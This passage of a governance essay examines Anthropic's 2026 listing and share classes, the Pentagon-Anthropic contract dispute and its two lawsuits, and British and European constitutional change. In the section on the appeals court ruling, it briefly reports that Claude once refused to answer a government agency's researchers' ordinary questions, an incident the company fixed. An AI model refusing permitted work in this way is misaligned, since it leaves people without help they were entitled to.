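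Ninety days is a serious delay for a company with competitors. If progress ran at ten times the normal speed, that would be about two and a half years' worth. But the power covers only deployment. In Hadshar and MacAskill's scenario, a company could get far ahead by using its best models for internal research without releasing them, so the board would need a say over internal use as well. The parties to a contract can also agree to change it, as the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft illustrates. The essay requires only that Anthropic not be able to change the contract alone.

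### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

The question in the essay was what would become of Anthropic's values after a stock listing. The company went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The opening price valued the company at about $2 trillion.

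Anthropic's IPO seems only a small step towards Bostrom's model. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected to sell up to 20% of the offered shares to individual investors. But the offering came to roughly 7% of the shares outstanding, so individuals could have bought up to about 1.5% of the company that way.

Voting rights are a separate question. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes the classes.

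| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
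| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The co-founders' company holds a single class F share, and its members decide by majority how to use it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains that any four of the seven can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote. The founders' own class A shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists, add up to about 13% of the company. Bostrom's class C owners would lose influence if AGI Corp issued many more ordinary shares, whereas Anthropic's founders keep their 50.1% however many class A shares the company issues, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

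The trust is supposed to consist of five independent trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects four of the seven directors, and the founders in effect choose the other three. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back a risky model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights".

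This arrangement divides power to some extent. The trustees can replace most of the board without asking the founders, and a single co-founder who refuses to join the others can save the trust. That makes it stronger than a document Anthropic could rewrite alone. It still falls short of the standard in the Free Systems essay, because no regulator, court or outside board takes part in the decision. The employees may also be weak allies of the trustees, since a delayed model could lower the price of their shares, which NPR values at $232 billion in total.

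If Anthropic were the first to build AGI, about a dozen trustees and co-founders would have the final say. Votes are also distributed no more equally than in the state project that Bostrom criticises. If seven people hold 50.1% of the votes and the remaining votes are spread as unevenly as stocks in general, the Gini coefficient is between 0.95 and 0.96. Even that understates the inequality, because 50.1% of the votes is enough to decide any simple majority vote.

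Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on progress of the kind Hadshar and MacAskill describe. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. He expects the founders' special share to lapse eventually and leave the trust in charge, but well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have radically transformed the world. He also thinks the trust looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If he is right on both points, the trust, which is meant to be the long-run safeguard, may take charge only after the most important decisions have been made.

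The company's suppliers are a reason to doubt that its progress would be concentrated enough for Hadshar and MacAskill's scenario. Amazon and Google each own Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, mostly non-voting, and also rent it computing power. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. About $70 billion of that is due within a year, roughly what the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate, although it also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. As long as Anthropic needs its suppliers' data centres, anyone who wanted to slow it down might have more success through them than through shareholder meetings.

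Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure that AI systems are safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". He may well mean it, and as one of seven founders he has more power than most chief executives to keep his word. But a sincere leader can still break his word, as Frederick the Great did.

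### OpenAI has not listed yet

OpenAI is still a private company controlled by its nonprofit foundation, with Microsoft holding about 27% after the 2025 restructuring. In November 2026 Greg Brockman said that OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) adds that SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX were among those discussing a new funding round. Foreign investment in an American AI company is thus already normal, as Bostrom would wish, although it comes from very large investors rather than the general public.

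By 1 December OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027. It was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September, because investors had shown less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). A company that struggles to raise money may have to offer investors better terms, possibly including voting rights.

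Alphabet and Meta, two other leading developers, are publicly traded, but as Bostrom notes, a few people hold the controlling stakes. The status quo therefore resembles his model much more in who can share the profits than in who can vote. Concentrated voting control is hard to change after a listing, since Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders. Anyone who wants OpenAI's votes spread more widely would do better to press for it before the company settles its share classes than after trading begins.

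## The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute of 2026: rules set by contract terms

A government that buys models from a leading AI company has to agree with the company on how it may use them, whoever owns the company. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Existing law had gaps on both subjects, so the two sides fought over what limits the contract should set.

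### Two exclusions and an ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

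These two exclusions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon had not treated the exclusions as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead of its own restrictions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. He gave them 180 days, which ran out on 8 July, according to the Oxford researcher Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

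Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*) that the boundaries of the two categories were unclear and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate individual uses with a vendor. The official also claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's role in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this.

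Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for companies such as Huawei that were linked to adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

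Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes this as a potential death sentence for any company that relies on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips.

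In a memo on 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. The company received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI signs instead

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. Urwin (2026), in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here’s Why*, quotes the company's blog post, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit scores. The first two look much like Anthropic's exclusions. But according to Rosen, OpenAI also accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause and negotiated safeguards alongside it. She noted that the contract was not public, so outsiders couldn't check whether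 the clause or a safeguard would prevail if the two conflicted.

Altman soon conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and by 4 March he was trying to amend it. On 8 July OpenAI published a statement of national security principles. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes its description of the contracts, which lists the same three exclusions as the February post. It is therefore unclear from OpenAI's own summaries what, if anything, the amendment changed. The July statement rules out using the technology "to direct" autonomous weapons, wording that could still permit a system that proposes targets for a person to approve.

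Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language". OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, so in her view the Pentagon can't build them into weapons or sensors. OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved, and the company keeps control of its safety systems. She has a point, because Anthropic's exclusions depended entirely on the customer's good faith.

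However, this arrangement gives the supplier more practical control than Anthropic had. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model at all. A company that runs its own safety systems in the cloud presumably could interfere. The Pentagon still chose OpenAI, which suggests that it objected more to a supplier claiming the right to refuse than to a supplier being technically able to.

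Anthropic's terms are better documented because it sued. The court record includes months of emails, the government's memo and the formal notice.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
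| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
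| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Exclusion in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it the hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. She also pointed to the government's continued interest in working with the company on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills. But she assumed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

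The appeals court read the other statute more broadly. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only that Hegseth's judgment be reasonable, whether or not Anthropic had bad intent. The majority found his judgment reasonable partly because Claude had once refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. This seems to be the 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that appears in Judge Lin's order. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem.

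Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the appeals court majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. Judge Lin had found that changing Claude meant training a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the majority, thought this statute also required malicious intent.

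Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they have to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

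Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, many times the value of the original $200 million contract. A state can thus do great harm to a company it depends on, but in this case the US government did not get Claude on its own terms. Anthropic kept its exclusions. It signed the White House Accord on 29 September, one day before the Pentagon's deadline for ending all work with the company, and went public in November.

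Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may insist on "any lawful use". Even if Anthropic won both cases completely, that provision could stay in every other supplier's contract.

### How a clause spreads

In July 2025 the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's exclusions on surveillance and weapons as conditions of one deployment. The January memo replaced this kind of bargaining with a standard contract term, so an official who then agreed to a similar exclusion would have been departing from the Secretary's policy.

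Other suppliers had reason to accept the template because the Pentagon could go to their competitors. According to Axios, in February the Pentagon was pressing four developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, to accept "all lawful purposes" for classified and unclassified work. The official said one of the other three had agreed and the remaining two were more flexible than Anthropic. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a petition urging their companies to take Anthropic's position.

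The penalty for refusing also spread through the supply chain. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to write the ban on Anthropic's products into current and future contracts. More than a hundred worried business customers contacted Anthropic, and one partner stopped using Claude for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Rosen adds that the effects could reach allies, since the British Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir.

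Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. The official who spoke to Axios had conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly. The longer commanders use AI, the more reason they have to resist later restrictions, whichever company supplies the model.

Legislators moved more slowly. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). By July, the month the Pentagon's 180 days ran out, a Senate committee had approved such rules (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Wilbanks and Chappell welcomed the Senate's efforts but saw important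 gaps in the protection of civilians (*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026).

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders expected to release the final bill within days. The latest bargaining had been over chip sales to China.

International rules are further off. In November, 128 countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, after some governments rejected the word "negotiate", according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*. The same newsletter mentions a new executive order directing federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work, which could make it harder for legislators to find out what the contracts allow.

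An "any lawful use" clause also changes who benefits when Congress does nothing. Under Anthropic's exclusions, the Pentagon had to persuade Anthropic or find another supplier before it could use AI for domestic mass surveillance. The new clause lets it do whatever Congress has not prohibited, so it gains from inaction in the way Mahoney and Thelen describe.

### Who should set the limits

The government has a serious democratic argument. Voters chose the president and can remove members of Congress, but they have no say over Anthropic's directors. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military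 depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of its product. If it could, a different company might one day use the same power to stop the US from defending an ally.

For example, Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception to one of the exclusions. If that is accurate, it's easy to see why officers would object. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic had offered these calls as a way to relax its policy, and she found no evidence that it had sought any other role in operational decisions.

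Chatham House points out that sellers often restrict how customers use a technology. A dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do so. Anthropic's refusal could therefore block the Pentagon only to the extent that no other company could supply an equally good model. That was partly the case in early 2026, but the Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI within hours, so it did have another option.

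"Lawful" is harder to defend as a sufficient limit. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. But Rosen notes that the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is internal policy rather than a statute. The department can rewrite it, and so partly decides what its own suppliers have to allow on autonomous weapons. She adds that much military AI, such as software that suggests targets, falls below the directive's threshold, and that neither law nor policy has dealt properly with the harm such AI could do to civilians.

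AI can change what surveillance laws permit in practice even if the laws stay the same. An agency that could lawfully collect scattered records, but never had enough staff to combine them, could have a model do it. This is drift in Mahoney and Thelen's narrow sense, and Amodei describes it well when he complains that existing law was not written for AI.

The contracts filled these gaps poorly. Rosen notes that neither company's agreement prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners, and that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards in a hurry and without congressional oversight. She concludes that contracts can't substitute for a proper system of governance. OpenAI wrote in July that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. The government's democratic argument would be much stronger if "lawful" referred to limits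 that Congress had debated.

### A public dispute over a quiet change

The dispute was public, and we can date its meeting, deadline, presidential order and formal notice. People also understood that it was important. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, those who asked to file briefs in the appeals court included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. This counts against the idea that rules made by contract always go unnoticed.

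But most of the attention went to the punishment, which happened only because one supplier refused. If Anthropic had signed in January, probably only the trade press would have covered the new clause. The earlier exclusions also limited what the state could do with AI, and they operated for well over a year without much public argument. We hear about contract terms when the parties fall out, so a list of public disputes will miss most of the rules made this way.

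Chatham House concludes that the most consequential decisions about AI, such as whether it may kill without human oversight, "are not being made in legislatures and international forums, but in contract negotiations". Chatham House and Rosen both describe a shift in who decides, though neither calls it constitutional change. Trump did invoke the Constitution, accusing Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

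The strongest evidence of a lasting change is the appeals court's reading of the supply chain statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could now use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. That would be conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If so, a supplier negotiating over a single clause has to consider its business with every other military contractor. A rehearing could undo much of this, so it is too early to call the change locked in.

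Congress could change the rules more directly. Because the contracts allow only lawful uses, a statute against fully autonomous weapons, for example, would narrow every supplier's terms at once, without renegotiation. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though the poll didn't cover military AI specifically. These majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so the most promising route is probably the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

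## Britain and the European Union: constitutions without a single founding act

Rules that grow out of AI contracts are too new for anyone to know where they lead, but Britain and the European Union have much longer records. Neither got its present constitutional order from a single founding document. Historians can say fairly precisely who gained power at each step, and whether people at the time thought they were changing the basic rules.

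### A constitution kept in many places

The House of Commons Library's *The United Kingdom constitution* (2025) quotes the Law Wales website's correction of the common claim that Britain's constitution is unwritten: most of the rules are in writing, but "they cannot be found conveniently written down all in one place". Israel and New Zealand also lack a fully codified constitution.

The legal scholar Paul Craig distinguishes constitutions by how much of them is written and how far people regard them as superior to ordinary law. Britain's constitution is mostly written but has little special status because Parliament can change almost any part of it by a simple majority. The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was also written but easy to remove.

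Some of Britain's most important constitutional rules are not law. In 1885 the Oxford jurist A. V. Dicey distinguished the rules that courts enforce from the "conventions of the constitution", the understandings, habits and practices that govern how ministers, peers and monarchs behave. Dicey wrote that when British people call a politician's conduct unconstitutional, they don't mean that it is illegal. For example, the monarch may legally refuse to sign a bill that both Houses of Parliament have passed, but no monarch has done so since 1708, and a refusal today would cause a crisis.

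This arrangement might not last. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said that his plans to devolve power strengthen the case for a written constitution, according to the House of Lords Library's *The constitution by topic*.

### How the Lords lost their veto

The House of Lords, whose members were mostly hereditary peers, once had a full legal veto over bills from the elected House of Commons. Dymond and Deadman (2006), in *The Salisbury Doctrine*, trace how it lost that veto. No statute had changed the Lords' powers by the 1860s, but the journalist Walter Bagehot already described their veto as "a sort of hypothetical veto". The peers might reject a bill two or three times, but they gave way if the Commons kept sending it back.

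The third Marquess of Salisbury, a Conservative peer who later became prime minister, gave the House of Lords a reason to use its veto again. He argued that the Commons did not always speak for the nation, so the Lords should hold up important bills until voters had approved them at an election. In 1868 the peers rejected a Liberal bill on the established Church of Ireland. The Liberals then won an election fought largely on that question, and the peers let a more far-reaching bill through. In a private letter of 1872, Salisbury recommended his doctrine partly because it would be "so rarely applicable as practically to place little fetter upon our independence".

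In practice the Lords used the veto almost entirely against Liberal governments. The Liberal prime minister Lord Rosebery complained to Queen Victoria in 1894 that there was practically no House of Lords while the Conservatives governed, but that it came to life as soon as the Liberals took office. After the Liberals won again in 1906, the peers wrecked their bills on education, voting and pub licensing, and the public hardly reacted. The Lords were selective, though, and let through a bill that gave trade unions legal privileges.

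In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed a budget that would tax high incomes more heavily and tax capital gains on land. On 30 November the House of Lords rejected the entire Finance Bill. Two days later the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, asked the Commons to declare this "a breach of the Constitution and a usurpation of the rights of the Commons".

According to Hansard, Asquith accepted that the Lords had a legal right to reject the 1909 Finance Bill. But he argued that much of the constitution rested on usage, and that some legal powers had fallen out of use until they were "dormant, moribund, and for all practical purposes dead". One was the royal veto, and he said that a minister who advised the King to use it would deserve impeachment. Another was the Lords' power over taxes. They had interfered with the Commons' finances only once in recent times, when they blocked the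 repeal of a tax on paper in 1860, and the Commons got its way a year later. People had relied on the convention that the Lords left taxes to the Commons, since most of the new taxes had been collected for months on the strength of Commons resolutions alone. Asquith also quoted the opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, who had said only two years earlier that the Lords could not touch money bills.

Balfour replied that the supposed tradition was very young. Governments had put all the year's taxes into a single bill only since about 1860, so the peers could not have rejected a budget of this kind before then. The Commons had once conceded that the Lords could reject a money bill, though not write or amend one. His best and most general argument was that a power meant for emergencies is bound to be used rarely, so rare use cannot prove that it has lapsed. He hoped the power would never be abandoned,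 and added, "I do not think it will ever be taken away."

Parliament took it away 20 months later. The Liberals lost their majority at an election in January 1910 and afterwards depended on Irish and Labour members. In March Asquith asked the Commons to consider the relations between the two Houses, reminding members that less than three years before they had resolved to restrict the Lords' veto (Hansard (1910)). Talks between the parties failed, and a second election in December produced much the same Commons.

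Under the Parliament Bill that followed, the Lords could no longer reject money bills, and most other bills would become law if the Commons passed them three times over two years. The peers tried to have questions of "great gravity" sent to a referendum instead. They gave in on 10 August 1911, by 131 votes to 114, after the government revealed that the King had agreed to create up to 500 new peers, if necessary, to outvote the bill's opponents. About 300 Conservative and allied peers abstained.

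### From a reason to block to a reason to give way

Labour won a majority of 156 in 1945, but the House of Lords was overwhelmingly Conservative and could still delay most bills for two years. The Conservative leader in the Lords, Viscount Cranborne, was a grandson of the third Marquess of Salisbury and later inherited the title. That August he said it would be "constitutionally wrong" for the peers to oppose proposals that the government had put to the voters at the recent election. He reached an understanding along these lines with Labour's leader in the Lords, Viscount Addison.

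This became known as the Salisbury convention. King's College London's *The Salisbury-Addison Convention* lists three duties: the Lords should pass a manifesto bill at second reading, the vote on its general principle; they should not wreck it with amendments; and they should send it back to the Commons in reasonable time. The third Marquess had used the doctrine to justify blocking bills, and his grandson now used it to justify letting them through, which is close to what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. The third Marquess had expected the doctrine to restrain the peers only rarely. But Labour's 1945 manifesto named industries it would nationalise, so the doctrine now protected the most important parts of the government's programme.

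The politicians involved understood their agreement differently. In 1948 Addison rejected the idea of a mandate, because it implied that the peers could throw out anything that had not been in a manifesto. In 1949 Cranborne, by then Lord Salisbury, told the peers that letting manifesto bills pass was their "general practice", not an obligation. Lord Carrington, who later led the Conservatives in the Lords and followed the convention himself, doubted that it was a formal constitutional doctrine.

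Labour feared that the peers' goodwill would not be enough to protect its plan to nationalise steel, because they could still delay a bill for two years and so kill one introduced late in a Parliament. The Parliament Act 1949 cut the delay to one year. The Lords refused to pass it, so the government used the 1911 Act to enact it without them. As late as 2005, opponents of a ban on hunting with dogs argued in court that this had been illegitimate, but they lost.

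Only some of these steps looked constitutional to the people who took them.

| Step | Form | Seen as constitutional at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Lords stop insisting on their veto, after 1832 | Habit | By observers such as Bagehot |
| Third Marquess's doctrine, 1868-72 | Speeches and a private letter | By the peers who debated it |
| Lords wreck Liberal bills, 1892-1909 | Votes on individual bills | By Liberal leaders, but the public seemed indifferent |
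| Lords reject the budget, 1909 | A single vote | Yes, though the parties disagreed about whether it was a breach |
| Parliament Act 1911 | Statute, after two elections | Yes, by both sides |
| Salisbury convention, 1945 | A speech and an understanding between two party leaders | Cranborne used the word, then described it as a practice |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Statute, passed without the Lords | Yes, by both sides |

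The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) calls the 1911 Act one of Britain's most important constitutional laws, yet governments have rarely had to use it. A UK Parliament list names seven Acts that became law without the consent of the House of Lords, the latest in 2004. Day to day, the Salisbury-Addison convention does much to restrain the Lords, and its scope is still growing as governments claim that it covers more. In 2017 ministers told a parliamentary committee that it also protects governments without a Commons majority, a reading that obviously benefits any such government (UK Parliament's *The Salisbury-Addison Convention*).

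The Lords' rejection of the budget is the best candidate for a decisive moment. The Commons had resolved to restrict the Lords in 1907, but nothing came of it. Rejecting the budget forced an election on the issue, and the peers' position probably would have survived longer if they had accepted the taxes. At the time, Asquith called the dispute "a momentous and, perhaps, a decisive stage" in a controversy that had already lasted decades. But the rejection was decisive partly because successive reforms had given more people the vote, which made an unelected veto much harder to defend.

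### What judges will and won't enforce

When Britain left the European Union, its courts had to decide what legal force a convention has. In 1998 a minister, Lord Sewel, told the House of Lords that the government expected a convention to develop under which the UK Parliament would not normally legislate on matters devolved to Scotland without the Scottish Parliament's consent. The convention did develop. Governments wrote it into a memorandum of understanding in 2001, and Parliament put it into a statute in 2016.

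In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled in the *Miller* case that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before they could give notice to leave the EU. The Scottish and Welsh governments argued that the devolved legislatures also had to consent to that Act, but the judges unanimously disagreed. They wrote that judges are "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions; they are merely observers", so they could recognise that a convention existed but not rule on its scope. They noted that the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. The Scotland Act 2016 did not help the Scottish government, because under the Act Parliament "will not normally" legislate without consent. The judges concluded that Parliament had entrenched this as a political convention rather than turning it into a legal rule.

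The UK Supreme Court took its account of what holds a constitutional convention in place from the Supreme Court of Canada. Politicians who ignore a convention may lose an election or their office, but the courts will not stop them. The Sewel convention, under which Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the devolved legislatures' consent, had worked well while consent was easy to get. In January 2020 all three legislatures refused consent to the bill that implemented Britain's withdrawal agreement, and Parliament passed it anyway.

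The judges went further in 2019. That August Prime Minister Boris Johnson advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament from the second week of September until 14 October. During a prorogation neither House can meet or question ministers, and most unfinished bills lapse. Britain was due to leave the EU on 31 October. No statute said how long a prorogation could last or what reasons would justify it.

According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019), all eleven judges found that the prime minister's advice to the Queen to prorogue Parliament was unlawful. They relied on two unwritten principles, that Parliament can make laws everyone must obey and that ministers answer to Parliament. The prime minister therefore has no power to prorogue Parliament if doing so frustrates its ability to make laws or hold ministers to account without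 reasonable justification. This prorogation took up five of the eight weeks before Brexit was due, although preparing for a new session normally takes four to six days. The only evidence of the government's reasons was a memo that did not explain why Parliament had to stop for so long. The prorogation was void, so Parliament could carry on.

The judges said they were defining the limits of a legal power, as courts had done since at least 1611, rather than enforcing a convention. That distinction is less clear than it sounds, because ministers' accountability to Parliament rests largely on convention. Critics such as the legal philosopher John Finnis accused the court of turning convention into law. Lady Hale, who delivered the judgment, called the case a "one-off". In 2022 Parliament needed only an ordinary statute to bar the courts from reviewing a related power, the dissolution of Parliament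 before an election.

The court also declined to consider Johnson's motives, since the effect on Parliament was enough to decide the case. This kind of test suits gradual change, in which a series of decisions, each made for innocent reasons, may lead to a harmful result.

### How judges wrote a constitution for Europe

Judges brought about much of the constitutional change in the European case. Six countries signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957 to create the European Economic Community, a common market. The treaty set up a Court of Justice in Luxembourg and allowed national judges to ask it how to interpret the treaty. It did not specify whether ordinary people could rely on the treaty in national courts, or what happened when it conflicted with a national statute.

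The Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos raised the first question after Dutch customs charged it 8% duty on a chemical imported from West Germany. The company said the rate had been 3% when the treaty came into force, and the treaty forbade members to raise duties on each other's goods. Under the usual view of international law, that was a matter between governments. The Dutch, Belgian and German governments, three of the six members, told the court that the company could not rely on the treaty, and the court's own adviser, the advocate general, agreed. In February 1963 the court ruled that the company could rely on it, a principle lawyers call direct effect. The judges held that the states had created "a new legal order" whose subjects included their citizens as well as themselves.

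The second question came from Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who refused to pay a small electricity bill to protest against the nationalisation of Italy's power industry. The nationalisation law was newer than the treaty, and Italy's constitutional court had just held that the newer law prevailed. In *Costa v ENEL* in July 1964, the Court of Justice held that national law could not override Community law, because otherwise the treaty would mean something different in each country. The Treaty of Rome does not mention this principle, which is called primacy.

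Each ruling would have mattered much less without the other. Direct effect let people rely on Community law in national courts, and primacy meant that it overrode conflicting national law there. Governments find it much harder to disobey their own judges than to ignore an international tribunal. Any importer with a grievance could now bring a case that previously only governments or the European Commission could have brought.

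The law professor Eric Stein told this story in a 1981 article, "Lawyers, Judges, and the Making of a Transnational Constitution". He argued that the court had built a federal type of constitutional framework while politicians and the press treated it with "benign neglect". But the governments could hardly have been unaware, since several had opposed the outcome in court. They lost, and the rulings seemed technical enough to tolerate.

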